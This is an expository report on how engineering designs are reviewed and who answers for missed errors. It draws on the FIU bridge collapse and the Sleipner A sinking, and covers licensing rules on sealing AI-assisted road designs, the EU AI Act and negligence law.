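A road safety audit typically takes one to three weeks, according to *Audit Team Prepare Audit Report* from CIHT, the British highway engineers' institution. A design can meet the standards and still be unsafe because the designer used the minimum value for several elements at once, according to *Proactive Identification* from the World Road Association (PIARC). Optimisers tend towards minimum values, so they are likely to produce more such designs.

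Auditors rely on judgement, so two teams may report different faults. *A Procedure to Improve Safety Inspections Effectiveness and Reliability* examined a related task, the inspection of existing two-lane rural roads. Different inspectors ranked the safety issues, and their rankings agreed to a statistically significant degree for the majority of issues. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which in its basic form is

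*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

where *A* is the share of cases on which the inspectors agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance.

A statistically significant kappa means only that inspectors agree more often than chance would explain. Suppose two teams each flag 10 of 100 sites, and five of those sites are the same. The teams agree on 90 sites, the five that both flag and the 85 that neither flags. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. This kappa may well be significant even though each team missed half of the sites the other flagged.

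The overlap can also give a rough detection rate without seeded errors. Each team found five of the ten faults the other found, which implies a detection rate of 50% if all the flagged faults are real and the teams work independently. The road would then have about 20 faults, of which the two teams together found 15. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious faults, so they probably both missed more than five. An agency could apply this method to a preliminary design by commissioning two separate audits.

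Changes to construction contracts are another possible source of evidence, but they can mislead an agency about safety. A contractor who finds that a culvert doesn't fit will ask for a change, which reveals the error to the agency, but can build a bend exactly as drawn even if drivers can't see far enough around it. An agency that judged its reviewers by contract changes would therefore learn least about the errors that injure drivers.

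Austroads' *National Harmonisation of Road Safety Audit Practice* (2026) estimates that a common Australian audit practice would need to prevent only 0.07 fatal crashes a year, or about one every 14 years, to cover its costs. This is a break-even figure and does not show whether common rules would prevent that many crashes.

### The Florida International University bridge

A formal independent review missed a very large error in the design of a footbridge for Florida International University (FIU) in Miami. On March 15, 2018, the unfinished 174-foot span fell onto an eight-lane road, killing six people and injuring ten. In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, places the failure at the connection between the deck and truss members 11 and 12.

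The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the load on this connection and overestimated its resistance to shear, the force that makes one part slide past another. Construction Dive, a trade publication, reports that the real load was almost double FIGG's figure. Even a connection designed with 50% more strength than it seemed to need would fail under that load.

FIGG hired another firm, Louis Berger, for an independent peer review of the bridge. According to Construction Dive, Louis Berger did not have enough budget to evaluate the connections. Equipment World's account of the NTSB findings reports that the firm also did not analyze the stages of construction, saying this would have exceeded the budget and taken more time. The span failed at a connection and fell during construction.

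The error was probably not hard to find for an engineer who checked that connection, because a correct recalculation of the load on it would have given almost twice FIGG's answer. The scope of a review can therefore matter as much as the reviewer's skill. If a reviewer finds 80% of the errors in the parts they examine, but those parts contain only 70% of the design's errors, the reviewer finds 56% of all the errors.

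The public bodies relied on others to find the mistake. According to the NTSB, the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) had delegated oversight of the project to the university. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019) reports that the university has maintained that it relied on professionals to notify it of safety concerns. FDOT had not prequalified Louis Berger for such a review, and Equipment World reports that the NTSB criticised FDOT for failing to notice. Texas plan reviewers who verify only that someone approved the schematic also depend on an earlier check being sound.

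The deaths could still have been prevented when cracks appeared three weeks before the collapse. The cracks grew to 40 times the commonly accepted size, but the NTSB found that FIGG's engineer of record did not recognise their significance or obtain an independent review of the plan to deal with them. The bridge fell immediately after crews tightened its support rods. The equivalent mistake on a road project would be to review the original alignment carefully but let a late revision through unchecked.

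Bridges differ from road alignments in ways that limit the comparison. A badly designed bridge may crack, but a bend where drivers can't see far enough ahead can stay in use for decades, with a crash every few years that the police attribute to speed. The load on a bridge connection also has a fairly definite right answer, whereas competent engineers can disagree about where a road should go.

### Sleipner A and the computer's answer

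Trust in a computer's answer played a larger part in the loss of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform whose concrete base sank in a fjord in August 1991. NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, puts the cost at about $700 million and reports no injuries.

The base had 24 large concrete cells, with small triangular structures called tricells where the cells met. Engineers had calculated the forces by the finite element method, which analyses a structure as many small connected pieces. Their inaccurate model of the tricells underestimated the shear by 47%, according to SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation. The real shear was therefore about 1.9 times the calculated value, an error about as large as FIGG's.

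A rough hand calculation can expose an error this large. If water presses evenly on a wall held in the same way at both ends, each end carries half the load. The shear at each end, for every metre of the wall's height, is

*V* = *pL*/2

where *p* is the pressure and *L* is the span. To use round numbers rather than the platform's own, water 60 metres deep exerts a pressure of about 600 kilonewtons per square metre. On a wall that spans 4 metres, the shear at each end is about 1,200 kilonewtons. A computer result of 640 should make the engineer stop and look for the reason. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016) points out that engineers can often predict from experience where the greatest forces will occur.

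Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that help concrete resist shear, because the analysis had seriously underestimated the shear force. If the designers had continued the stirrups higher up the wall, the tricell could have resisted about 20 more metres of water. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) counts the analysis and the arrangement of the steel as two simultaneous errors, but they were not fully independent. A checker who compared the stirrups with the calculated shear could have found that they matched, even though the shear value was wrong.

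The diagnosis is well supported. The builder's investigation and another inquiry reached the same main conclusion, and tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed it, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) now has a form for this kind of check, the *Calculation model design and check certificate*. The checker uses it to confirm that the results of a software calculation are consistent with its inputs and with expectations. This works best if the checker writes down the expected answer before seeing the output, because an expectation formed afterwards may just repeat the output.

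### What failures leave out

FIU and Sleipner A became well known because they failed, so they can't show how often review works. If nine out of ten collapsed bridges had an underfunded review, that would be strong evidence against such reviews if only one in ten of all bridges had one, but no evidence if nine in ten did. The overall share is unknown because nobody investigates underfunded reviews of bridges that are still standing.

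Investigators also have the advantage of knowing what broke. Before the collapse in Miami, the connection that failed was one of several in the truss. Ren and colleagues add that investigators of structural failures mostly stop once they have found a human error, without asking what led to it. They are therefore not surprised that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of failures to human error. An agency cannot tell from such a figure whether to replace the engineer, extend the schedule or pay for a wider review.

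In *Practical examples of successful design review*, Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues describe reviews that worked. Their examples are a useful corrective to the failure reports, but they also come from cases with a known outcome. To estimate fairly how well design checking works, an agency would have to recheck a random sample of approved designs, including those that have caused no trouble.

### Which weaknesses AI could change

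AI could help most by widening the scope of checks. Louis Berger left the construction stages out of its check because of the time and money they required, and software could reduce both. On a road, a program could calculate the sight distance at every bend for little more time and money than it takes to check one. But someone still has to ask for each type of check, because a program that only checks the radius of every curve will not check the barriers beside it.

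Shared assumptions would still be a problem with AI, and AI could make the problem worse. A second program that uses the same faulty ground model as the optimiser will repeat the optimiser's error. Two language models trained on the same outdated manual may both cite the wrong clause, whereas two engineers from different firms might have disagreed. A useful second check needs different data or a different method, such as the hand formula for the tricell wall.

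Software can partly relieve checkers' shortage of time. People get about one in 80 table look-ups wrong, and a conventional program that reads the right table can do this work more reliably. Checkers would then have more time to look for unstated constraints, though whether they get that time depends on the fee and the schedule, as it did in Miami.

AI would not settle who should choose the reviewer. In Germany, according to *Challenges when enhancing the infrastructure*, the engineer who reviews a structural design acts as a trustee of the public administration, whereas FIGG hired its own reviewer. *Qualifications and internal checks versus independent proof of structural design* (2017) describes an intense European debate about how far internal checks can replace independent ones. A checker in the designer's office, even a good AI one, uses the designer's inputs, and the designer decides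 what to do about its findings. These are reasons to keep an outside reviewer, though a firm with a good AI checker may argue that it no longer needs one.

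## Licensing rules: when an engineer may seal an AI-assisted design

An outside reviewer can find errors in a road design, but the engineer of record takes responsibility for it by sealing it. American licensing rules let engineers seal only work that was under their responsible charge. This restriction predates AI and targets plan stamping, in which an engineer seals plans that an unlicensed designer has already finished. An engineer who seals an alignment produced by an optimiser may be doing much the same thing, depending on what they did before the software finished. Licensing bodies do not fully agree on how much involvement is enough.

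### Responsible charge

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) brings together the licensing boards of all US states and territories and drafts laws and rules for them to adopt. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work, which leaves open how close the control must be. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) are more exact. They accept that an engineer was in responsible charge of a plan or report only if the following conditions were all met and documented:

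1. The client asked the engineer, or the engineer's firm, for the work.
2. The engineer supervised its preparation and had input before it was complete.
3. The engineer reviewed the final version.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes to the final version, and made them.

An engineer who first sees a plan when it is finished can still review and change it, but had no input before then. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that the engineer must be active from conception to completion, and that reviewing already prepared drawings without having been involved in their development is not responsible charge.

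NCEES revises its model law, and states do not have to copy it. According to Samsami's 2026 preprint, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, the 2025 edition defines responsible charge by full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made. That wording puts more weight on what the engineer knows and less on when they became involved. An engineer who spent two days examining an AI-generated alignment in detail might be able to answer every question about it, despite having had no part in producing it.

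### Guidance from licensing boards

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that its existing rules were adequate for AI and wrote no new ones. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other software. Engineers should check that its outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. They should not use it for work outside their competence, and should know what it does with clients' data.

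North Carolina asks for much more. Its licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) say that an engineer must keep direct control of the work, oversee all data inputs and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The engineer should also direct the work throughout its development and keep records of calculations, inputs and outputs. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by the board's assistant executive director, adds that the engineer has the burden of demonstrating responsible charge. An engineer who checked an alignment carefully but kept no record of the check could therefore struggle to answer a complaint.

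NCEES adopted a position on AI at its 2025 annual meeting (NCEES, *2025 annual report*, 2026). The full text is in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter that the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent to its licensees that January. NCEES wants engineers to perform independent checks before anyone implements an AI output, and it urges state boards to write their own rules. The position does not define an independent check, so one engineer might recalculate the alignment from the survey, while another might just reread the output and claim to have complied. Idaho shared the position as guidance and has not made it law.

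The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador has more detailed guidance. Its regulator, Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May.

| Guidance | How the engineer should check | What to record | Telling the client about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2024 | Review outputs for completeness, accuracy and accepted practice | Nothing specific to AI | Not mentioned |
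| North Carolina, 2025 | Validate outputs and be able to reproduce them without AI | Inputs, outputs, calculations, assessments of the tool and validation | Not mentioned |
| NCEES position, 2025 | Make independent checks before implementation | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Not mentioned |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, 2026 | Verify outputs independently, by traditional methods or professional judgement | Tool and version, the role of AI, sources and validation | Required where AI materially influences the work |

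PEGNL also expects engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers before relying on it, and to find out where it fails. An engineer could test an optimiser by giving it a valley where a road already exists and comparing its design with that road. PEGNL accepts that nobody can inspect the internal logic of most language-model tools and asks for closer human review to compensate. Firms must approve particular tools and workflows, audit their AI systems and train their staff. A firm that hands out a chat assistant without instructions can therefore be at fault along with the engineer who trusts it.

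The guideline names automation bias as a risk that engineers must manage. For high-risk work, such as structural design, it requires safeguards like manual checks and redundancy. It does not mention road geometry, so a road engineer would have to decide whether a junction layout is high-risk. The weakest part is the requirement to verify outputs by traditional methods "or professional judgment", because automation bias distorts that judgement. A biased reviewer could meet the requirement by looking at a profile and finding it convincing.

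Guidance also has little effect if nobody notices when an engineer ignores it. North Carolina had about 34,000 licensed engineers in December 2025, and Evans reports 164 disciplinary cases for fiscal year 2025. About 48 of these (29%) concerned licensed engineers, or one for every 700, and they cover every kind of misconduct. Members of the public brought 47% of the engineering cases and other engineers 21%. A neighbour who complains about a flooding culvert cannot see whether the engineer opened the road profile before sealing the plans.

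Investigators may judge such complaints differently. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, tells investigators to expect inconsistent guidance until the rules are settled. She suggests asking whether AI was the right tool, whether it was used in the right way and under proper oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. These are her own views, and they leave each board to define "proper oversight."

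### Case 24-2: a careful report and careless plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the NSPE code of ethics applies to particular facts. The opinions do not bind licensing boards, but Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, is unusually close to the situation of a road designer using an AI tool.

In this case, a client wanted Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, to prepare a report on a groundwater contaminant, and plans and specifications for changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and had relied on a supervisor, who had since retired, to check drafts. Engineer A used AI to draft the report and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool, new to the market, to produce preliminary plans.

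Engineer A checked the report's key facts against professional journals, searched the web for copied phrases and adjusted some of the wording. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review and changed a few elements to suit the site. Engineer A did not tell the client about using AI for either document.

The client found the report satisfactory, although it seemed to have two authors, because the introduction was far more polished than the analysis of the monitoring data. The client told Engineer A to revise the plans, which had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required.

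The ethics board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly. It also found that use partly unethical, because Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board considered using AI for the plans acceptable in principle, but unethical in this case because Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge. It found no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although it encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

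The board's conclusion about disclosure seems inconsistent with its own discussion, which says that AI had shaped both documents so fundamentally that the duty to give credit for engineering work warranted disclosure. In Newfoundland and Labrador, Engineer A would have had to tell the client. Disclosure alone may not make reviewers much better at finding errors, since wrong advice misled the clinicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. But a reviewer who knew that AI had been used would know which mistakes to look for, and Engineer A's client found two that AI tools are prone to make.

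The finding on confidentiality also matters for roads, because landowners and speculators can use a list of candidate routes to see where an agency may soon buy land. An engineer who pastes that list into a public chat tool may have released it before the agency has chosen a route.

The board relied on two older cases. In Case 90-6, it had found it ethical for engineers to sign and seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design systems if they had prepared the documents themselves or directed the people who did. The introduction already named AI as the next step and warned that engineers might use such systems as a substitute for judgement. In Case 98-3, an engineer received an advertisement for a design program on CD-ROM that read, "never designed a highway before? No problem". The engineer bought the disc and began offering to design and build facilities despite having no experience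 of such work. The board found this unethical because the engineer lacked competence, and said that it was not rejecting the use of computers.

Case 98-3 does not settle Case 24-2, because Engineer A in Case 24-2 was competent. Engineer A failed to check the work adequately, and the board said that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

### Whether review after generation can be enough

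In Case 24-2, the board quotes NSPE's view that reviewing finished drawings is not responsible charge. Yet it accepts that the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control, mainly because of a thorough check after the AI had written the draft. Engineer A had supplied information and prompts for both the report and the plans, and the two differed mainly in how well they were reviewed. The board therefore seems to have given more weight to how carefully the AI's work was reviewed than to when.

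The stricter view rests on three premises:

1. An engineer may seal only work done under their responsible charge.
2. Responsible charge requires involvement in the engineering decisions before the design is complete.
3. An engineer who reviews an AI-generated design was not involved in its decisions.

If all three are true, the engineer may not seal the design, however good the review.

The restriction on sealing is well established, and its exceptions offer little room for AI-generated designs. A Utah statute reproduced by Counsel Stack lets an engineer seal plans that another licensed professional partly prepared, if the engineer identifies their own portion and reviews it thoroughly. The administrative code published by the Wisconsin Legislature (2025) allows the filing of plans prepared and sealed by a professional licensed in another state if they come with a sealed certificate from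 a Wisconsin professional. Both exceptions cover work for which a licensed person has already taken responsibility. An optimiser has no licence, so no one has taken professional responsibility for its output when the engineer receives it.

The 2022 model rules, NSPE's position and North Carolina clearly require early involvement, but the requirement is less clear elsewhere. Texas's opinion on AI covers oversight and review but doesn't specify when they must begin. The definition that Samsami attributes to the 2025 model law could also allow an engineer to join late and then learn everything about the design. Other American rules show that regulators can require early involvement more precisely. The federal bridge inspection standards, as Samsami notes, require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and to take an active part throughout the inspection, so an inspector who studied a drone's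 photographs the next day would not comply.

The claim that a reviewer was not involved in the decisions is the weakest of the three, because it is true of only some AI-assisted designs. It is true when an engineer receives a finished alignment from a client. But an engineer who chose the design speed, marked the wetlands and rejected six routes before the software produced a seventh has already made many of the important decisions in the design.

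If an engineer could treat any AI output as a draft, and so count any later correction as input before completion, a plan stamper could do the same with an unlicensed designer's drawings. The requirement of early input would then exclude nobody who changed a line before applying the seal.

A better route for an engineer who joins after the design has been produced is to redo the professional work. NCEES's rule for successor engineers applies when the original engineer is unavailable, when someone adapts a standard design to a site, or when an engineer from another jurisdiction has sealed the plans. The successor can take responsible charge by building a complete design file, with design criteria, calculations and code research, and by making any necessary changes, but need not redo the drafting. NCEES did not write this rule for AI, and an AI-generated alignment fits none of the three situations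 neatly. But the rule shows that boards can accept an engineer who was absent at the start if that engineer then performs what amounts to an independent check.

### Directing an intern and directing a program

NSPE's ethics board compares AI to an engineering intern. It says the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, understand the results and accept them only when they meet professional standards. The comparison supports engineers who seal an optimiser's alignments, since they can do all of this without drawing the alignments themselves, just as senior engineers have long sealed those drawn by juniors.

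Supervising an intern differs from supervising a program, though. An intern who takes a week to lay out a bypass gives the engineer several chances to review the unfinished design, when a question about the survey can still change the result. An optimiser may have nothing to show until it has finished. The engineer can also ask an intern why the road passes north of the farm, and the intern can remember the reason. A language model may write a plausible reason that played no part in choosing the route. Cornett's slogan, "supervise your intern, monitor your AI", suggests a less personal relationship with the program, although she does not develop the distinction.

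An overseas drafting office may be a closer comparison, because it works out of sight and sends back finished drawings. FBPE, Florida's engineering board, says that a Florida engineer must review, oversee and seal work that a firm outsources to such an office, and it describes stamping without meaningful oversight as a legal and ethical risk. Even when the drafters are skilled, the engineer needs to give instructions and check intermediate work. A firm could apply the same practice to an AI agent by requiring approval of the horizontal alignment before the agent starts on the profile.

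Setting constraints counts as involvement only in the decisions the constraints govern. Suppose the engineer of record for the bend described earlier specified the design speed, banking and minimum radius, but nobody specified a sight distance, and the optimiser returned the 440-metre curve. The engineer decided how sharp the curve could be, but nobody made an engineering decision about whether drivers could see past the barrier. NSPE requires the engineer, or people under the engineer's direction, to make the engineering decisions, so the omission makes the bend dangerous and also leaves part of the design outside the engineer's responsible charge.

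Rejecting alternatives can be good evidence of an engineer's involvement, depending on the reasons. An engineer who rejects a route because it puts a junction on a crest, adds that as a constraint and runs the search again has directed the design. Looking at ten routes and taking the cheapest is weaker evidence, because the software could apply that rule alone. The table is one reading of how the NCEES conditions might apply and is not based on any board's ruling.

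| What the engineer did | Whether it is likely to be responsible charge |
|---|---|
| Received a finished alignment and read it through | No, because the engineer had no input before completion |
| Set constraints, ran the search once and accepted the route | Doubtful, because the engineer did not consider choices that the constraints left open |
| Set constraints, rejected routes for recorded reasons, reran the search and checked the result | Probably, if the reasons and checks cover the decisions that affect safety |
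| Received a finished alignment, then redid the criteria, calculations and code research | Arguable by analogy with the rule for successors |

Architects face the same uncertainty. Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reports that the national council of architects' licensing boards considers it legitimate to question how AI might alter an architect's responsibility. ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says more firmly that AI cannot be held accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgement, but it does not specify how much of that judgement the engineer must exercise before the drawing is made.

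### Reproducing a route that changes with each run

North Carolina's reproduction test is the most concrete of the boards' requirements, but it is hard to apply to an optimiser. Modera's program returned different routes from the same inputs, so running it again may not give the same alignment. Even if it did, the engineer would not have reproduced the result independently. An engineer cannot search millions of alignments by hand, so if the board meant that the engineer must arrive at the same alignment without software, almost nobody could seal an optimised route.

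The test makes more sense if the engineer has to reproduce the properties of the chosen route. Given the coordinates and levels, an engineer can recalculate the curve radii, gradients, sight distances and earthwork volumes with conventional software or a calculator. An engineer can work out in a few minutes that the 440-metre bend needs a clear offset of 9.7 metres, which would expose the barrier standing only 3 metres from the centre of the lane. Like any independent check, this one must start from the survey, not the optimiser's ground model.

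Recalculation shows that a route is sound but not that it was a good choice. For that the engineer needs to show that the conclusion survives repeated runs. If each run has a probability *q* of finding a route within 1% of the lowest possible cost, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 10%, a single run has a 10% chance and twenty runs have an 88% chance. An engineer will not know *q*, but can save the results of every run and check whether the best ones keep improving. These records would let another engineer judge the choice even if the program never draws the same line again. They should include the program's version, settings and, where the program allows it, the number that starts its random search, so that the run could be repeated exactly.

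Some optimisers may not count as AI. The Texas board describes AI software as using machine learning, but an optimiser can search by explicit calculation without it. PEGNL's scope includes automated decision-making systems and could well cover such an optimiser. Responsible charge applies to the alignment however the firm produced it, so an engineer gains little by arguing about the label.

### Seals on preliminary designs

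Many preliminary designs carry no seal. NCEES requires one on final plans and reports that go to a client or public agency, but exempts preliminary documents that say in large bold letters that they are preliminary and not for construction, recording or implementation. State rules vary:

- State of New Jersey's *New Jersey Administrative Code* requires engineers to identify drafts conspicuously and lets them sign drafts, but forbids them to seal any.
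- Washington State Legislature's *WAC 196-23* (2025) counts documents for final agency approval or for use by clients as final, so they need a seal and a signature.
- Alabama requires the seal on drawings, plans and reports when the engineer issues them, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

The same schematic could therefore need a seal in one state and be barred from having one in another. In Case 24-2, Engineer A sealed a report clearly marked as a draft. The case facts describe this as consistent with state law, but it would have broken New Jersey's rule.

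CSI (2025), an American organisation for people who write construction specifications, says that a licensed professional must be in responsible charge even of documents that need no seal. It adds that preliminary design reports should typically carry a seal where an authority requires the report for a permit. The Texas statute, as reprinted in an EZ-PDH course for engineers, includes conceptual design and the "optimization of plans" in the practice of engineering. An unlicensed planner who runs an optimiser and sends the result to the agency as a design may therefore be practising engineering illegally.

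Early decisions eventually reach a sealed document, because the final plans show the alignment. By then the agency may have held its hearings and bought the land, and the engineer who seals the plans may work for a different firm from the one that chose the route. That engineer can confirm that each curve meets the standard, but moving the road will be very expensive. The final plans show only the chosen route, so they will not show whether the optimiser discarded a safer one because someone entered the wrong land price.

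The NCEES exemption also depends on a statement that the document is not for implementation, yet agencies use schematics to plan land purchases and negotiate with railways. An agency that wants someone to be accountable for the route before it acts could ask the engineer to sign a record of the design criteria, the input data, the routes considered and the reasons for rejecting those not chosen. This would be possible even in New Jersey, and it would document the engineer's involvement when the important choices were made.

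### Why the EU AI Act does not reach road design

American licensing rules constrain AI design software only through the engineer who uses it, but the European Union's AI Act regulates some AI systems directly. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias.

Road design software appears to fall outside the high-risk category. Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and four utility supplies. Samsami reads this as a closed list that excludes design and inspection. A program that helps control traffic on the finished bypass could be covered if it is a safety component, but the program used to choose the bypass's route appears not to be, because it is used before there is any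 traffic to manage.

Samsami points out that software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or builds profiles of them is high-risk under another entry. A design firm could therefore, oddly, have to meet Article 14 for a system that assigns jobs to its drafters but not for one that places a concrete barrier on a bend. Amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the main duties for the systems listed in Annex III until December 2, 2027.

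Samsami's analysis is a preprint mainly about construction platforms and bridge inspection, and no court has tested its reading of the list. But that reading fits the words "management and operation" well, and a regulator would have to stretch them to include the choice of an alignment years earlier.

Extending Article 14 to design software would help most with what a reviewer cannot control. The software's maker might have to show which constraints a search had applied, or mark the checks that the program had not run. American boards have no power over the maker through the engineer's licence. NSPE proposes applying the standards of professional engineering licensure to people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. A programmer who left sight distance out of an optimiser, and who currently answers to no licensing board for the omission, would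 then bear some responsibility for it.

Neither approach ensures that the reviewer has enough time. Samsami argues that a requirement for human oversight means little unless the organisation quantifies its review capacity and compares it with the volume of output. Suppose an optimiser returns 20 routes with 200 values each, and each value takes one minute to check. Checking all 4,000 values would take about 67 hours. An engineer with two eight-hour days can check 960 of them, or 24%, and should record which ones before sealing anything.

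## Courts, contracts and insurance: who pays for a missed error

A licensing board can discipline an engineer who seals a design without checking it, but does not compensate anyone. A driver hurt on the bend with the barrier would have to claim against the engineer, the engineer's firm, the road agency or the software vendor. Their legal positions differ widely. In California, for example, the agency may owe nothing even if its own reviewer missed the fault, but a private engineer who missed it does not have that protection.

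### What the injured driver must prove

Against the engineer, the driver would normally claim negligence. American courts generally require proof of five things:

1. Duty: the engineer had to take reasonable care not to harm the driver. A road designer can foresee that strangers will use the road, so this is rarely in doubt after an injury.
2. Standard of care: what a competent engineer would ordinarily have done.
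3. Breach: the engineer did less than that.
4. Causation: with proper care, the crash would not have happened or would have done less harm.
5. Loss: the driver suffered harm that money can compensate, such as medical bills and lost earnings.

Jurors do not know how engineers check a road profile, so each side normally calls engineers as expert witnesses, and the jury decides which of them to believe. The driver's expert might say that any competent designer calculates the sight distance on a bend with a barrier along its inside edge. The defence expert might answer that designers often leave this check until detailed design, when they fix the barrier's position. Both would be testifying about ordinary practice, and an engineer who followed it can make a mistake without being negligent.

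*Legal Perspectives* quotes a court as saying that the care an engineer must take is "directly proportional to the potential for harm" from the design. That case concerned structural connections whose failure could kill people, so the court treated the engineer's lapse as gross negligence. It might have called the same lapse inadvertence if nobody had been in danger. An engineer with time to check only a quarter of an optimiser's values would therefore find it hard to defend spending that time on errors that would do little harm.

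A claim can fail on causation even when the design is plainly wrong. At the design speed of 100 km/h, the driver hits the stopped car only because the barrier hides it. At 130 km/h, the driver would hit the car at about 126 km/h with the barrier and at about 92 km/h with the full sight distance, under the same assumptions about reaction and braking. The defence could argue that the speeding driver would have crashed anyway, but the driver could reply that the barrier made the crash much worse, which might still support a claim for part of the injury.

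### Could using AI, or not using it, be negligent?

Lawyers and engineers asked whether earlier software was changing the standard of reasonable practice. *Computerized Engineers* (1988) suggested that it might be, and warned of mistakes by engineers who relied on computers too much. AI could change the standard by altering how much checking a competent engineer does and by making some checks so easy that skipping them looks careless.

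The legal and insurance specialists interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute said that an AI error leads to liability when it influences an engineering decision without appropriate review. It is hard to say how much review is appropriate. If most engineers come to skim an optimiser's output because it is usually right, a defence expert could truthfully testify that skimming is ordinary practice. Automation bias across the profession could therefore lower the standard by which courts judge engineers.

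Courts don't always accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable care, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, American judges held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. Courts usually defer more to the customs of learned professions than to those of other industries. But an injured driver could cite licensing boards' guidance on AI as evidence that competent engineers knew they had to check its output.

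Engineering firms are wary of creating such evidence themselves. ACEC's *Guidelines on the Use of AI by Design Professional Firms* (2024) state more than once that they do not establish a standard of care, but they suggest that firms limit the size and complexity of AI output so that employees can review it thoroughly. An expert testifying for a driver could make the same point in court without relying on the guidelines. A firm that received twenty routes and checked two would then have to explain why it asked for so many.

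The opposite claim, that an engineer was negligent for *not* using AI, is harder to make today. Some of the institute's interviewees expect lawyers to start asking why a firm did not use an AI-assisted review. Learned Hand, one of the judges in the tugboat case, later proposed a test that fits this question. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss it could prevent and *P* is how much it lowers the chance of that loss. Suppose an AI checker costs a project $3,000, mostly in staff time spent on false alarms, and a serious crash would cost $4 million. If the checker lowers the chance of that crash by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $4,000 and a careful firm would use it. If it lowers the chance by only half as much, it is worth $2,000 and a careful firm could leave it out. The answer depends on the checker's detection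 rate, which vendors of road software have not published. Without one, an expert would struggle to show that omitting the checker was careless.

### Engineers who blamed the software

A search found no decided case about an engineer relying on AI, and none about relying on software in road design. The older cases concern buildings and ships, and much of what is known about them comes from second-hand accounts.

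*Professional Practices*, a column in the magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, said around 2002 that its writer knew of no substantive ruling in which an architect or engineer had escaped a finding of negligence by blaming a program. The column describes a structural engineer who used a widely distributed program to calculate floor thicknesses for a five-storey medical office building. The floors were too thin and drooped at the corners. Investigators found that the trade association that distributed the program knew of the defect and was preparing a revision when the engineer used the faulty version. The engineer's side argued that it was reasonable to rely on such a program, but the parties settled, so no court ruled on that argument.

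The argument was fairly good, because designers did not know about the defect and it arose only in limited circumstances. An engineer who missed the barrier on the bend would have a weaker case, because the program would have calculated the radius correctly, and anyone who read the list of constraints would have seen that sight distance was not checked. Blaming a program may also fail if the design broke a code, because some states then presume negligence, according to the column.

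HPAC Engineering's *The Computer in Engineering* (2013) describes two further cases. In *Carbotrade v. Veritas*, an engineer used simulation software without properly understanding it and bore full responsibility for the failure because more suitable software was available. In the other case, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow in 1978 after engineers had relied on an oversimplified computer model and ignored sagging during construction. HPAC says the engineers were fully responsible but cites no judgment in the Hartford case. The article is a student intern's summary of other publications, so it is better evidence of the law's general direction than of its details.

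The Hartford engineers' behaviour is easier to learn from than their legal position. Engineers Ireland's *Computers and engineering failure* points out that they had argued for buying the state-of-the-art program, so doubting its results would have meant doubting the purchase. A road agency that has announced a large saving from an optimiser puts its reviewers in a similar position. In court, it would be very hard to claim that trusting the software was reasonable if there was evidence that the roof had visibly sagged, or that a site visit had shown the barrier blocking the view.

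HPAC also reports an estimate by an American Society of Civil Engineers committee that users cause 58% of computer errors, software 25% and hardware 13%. The engineer is liable for users' mistakes, while a programming error might also make the vendor liable. Language-model agents make user errors harder to distinguish from software errors. If a designer asks for "a safe bend" and the agent sets a barrier too close, one expert might blame a vague instruction and another a defective product.

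### Design immunity

Public road agencies have a defence that private engineers lack, called design immunity, which protects an agency from liability for a design it approved in advance. California and other states have versions of it. California's is useful to study because the state's highest court has decided a case about sight distance.

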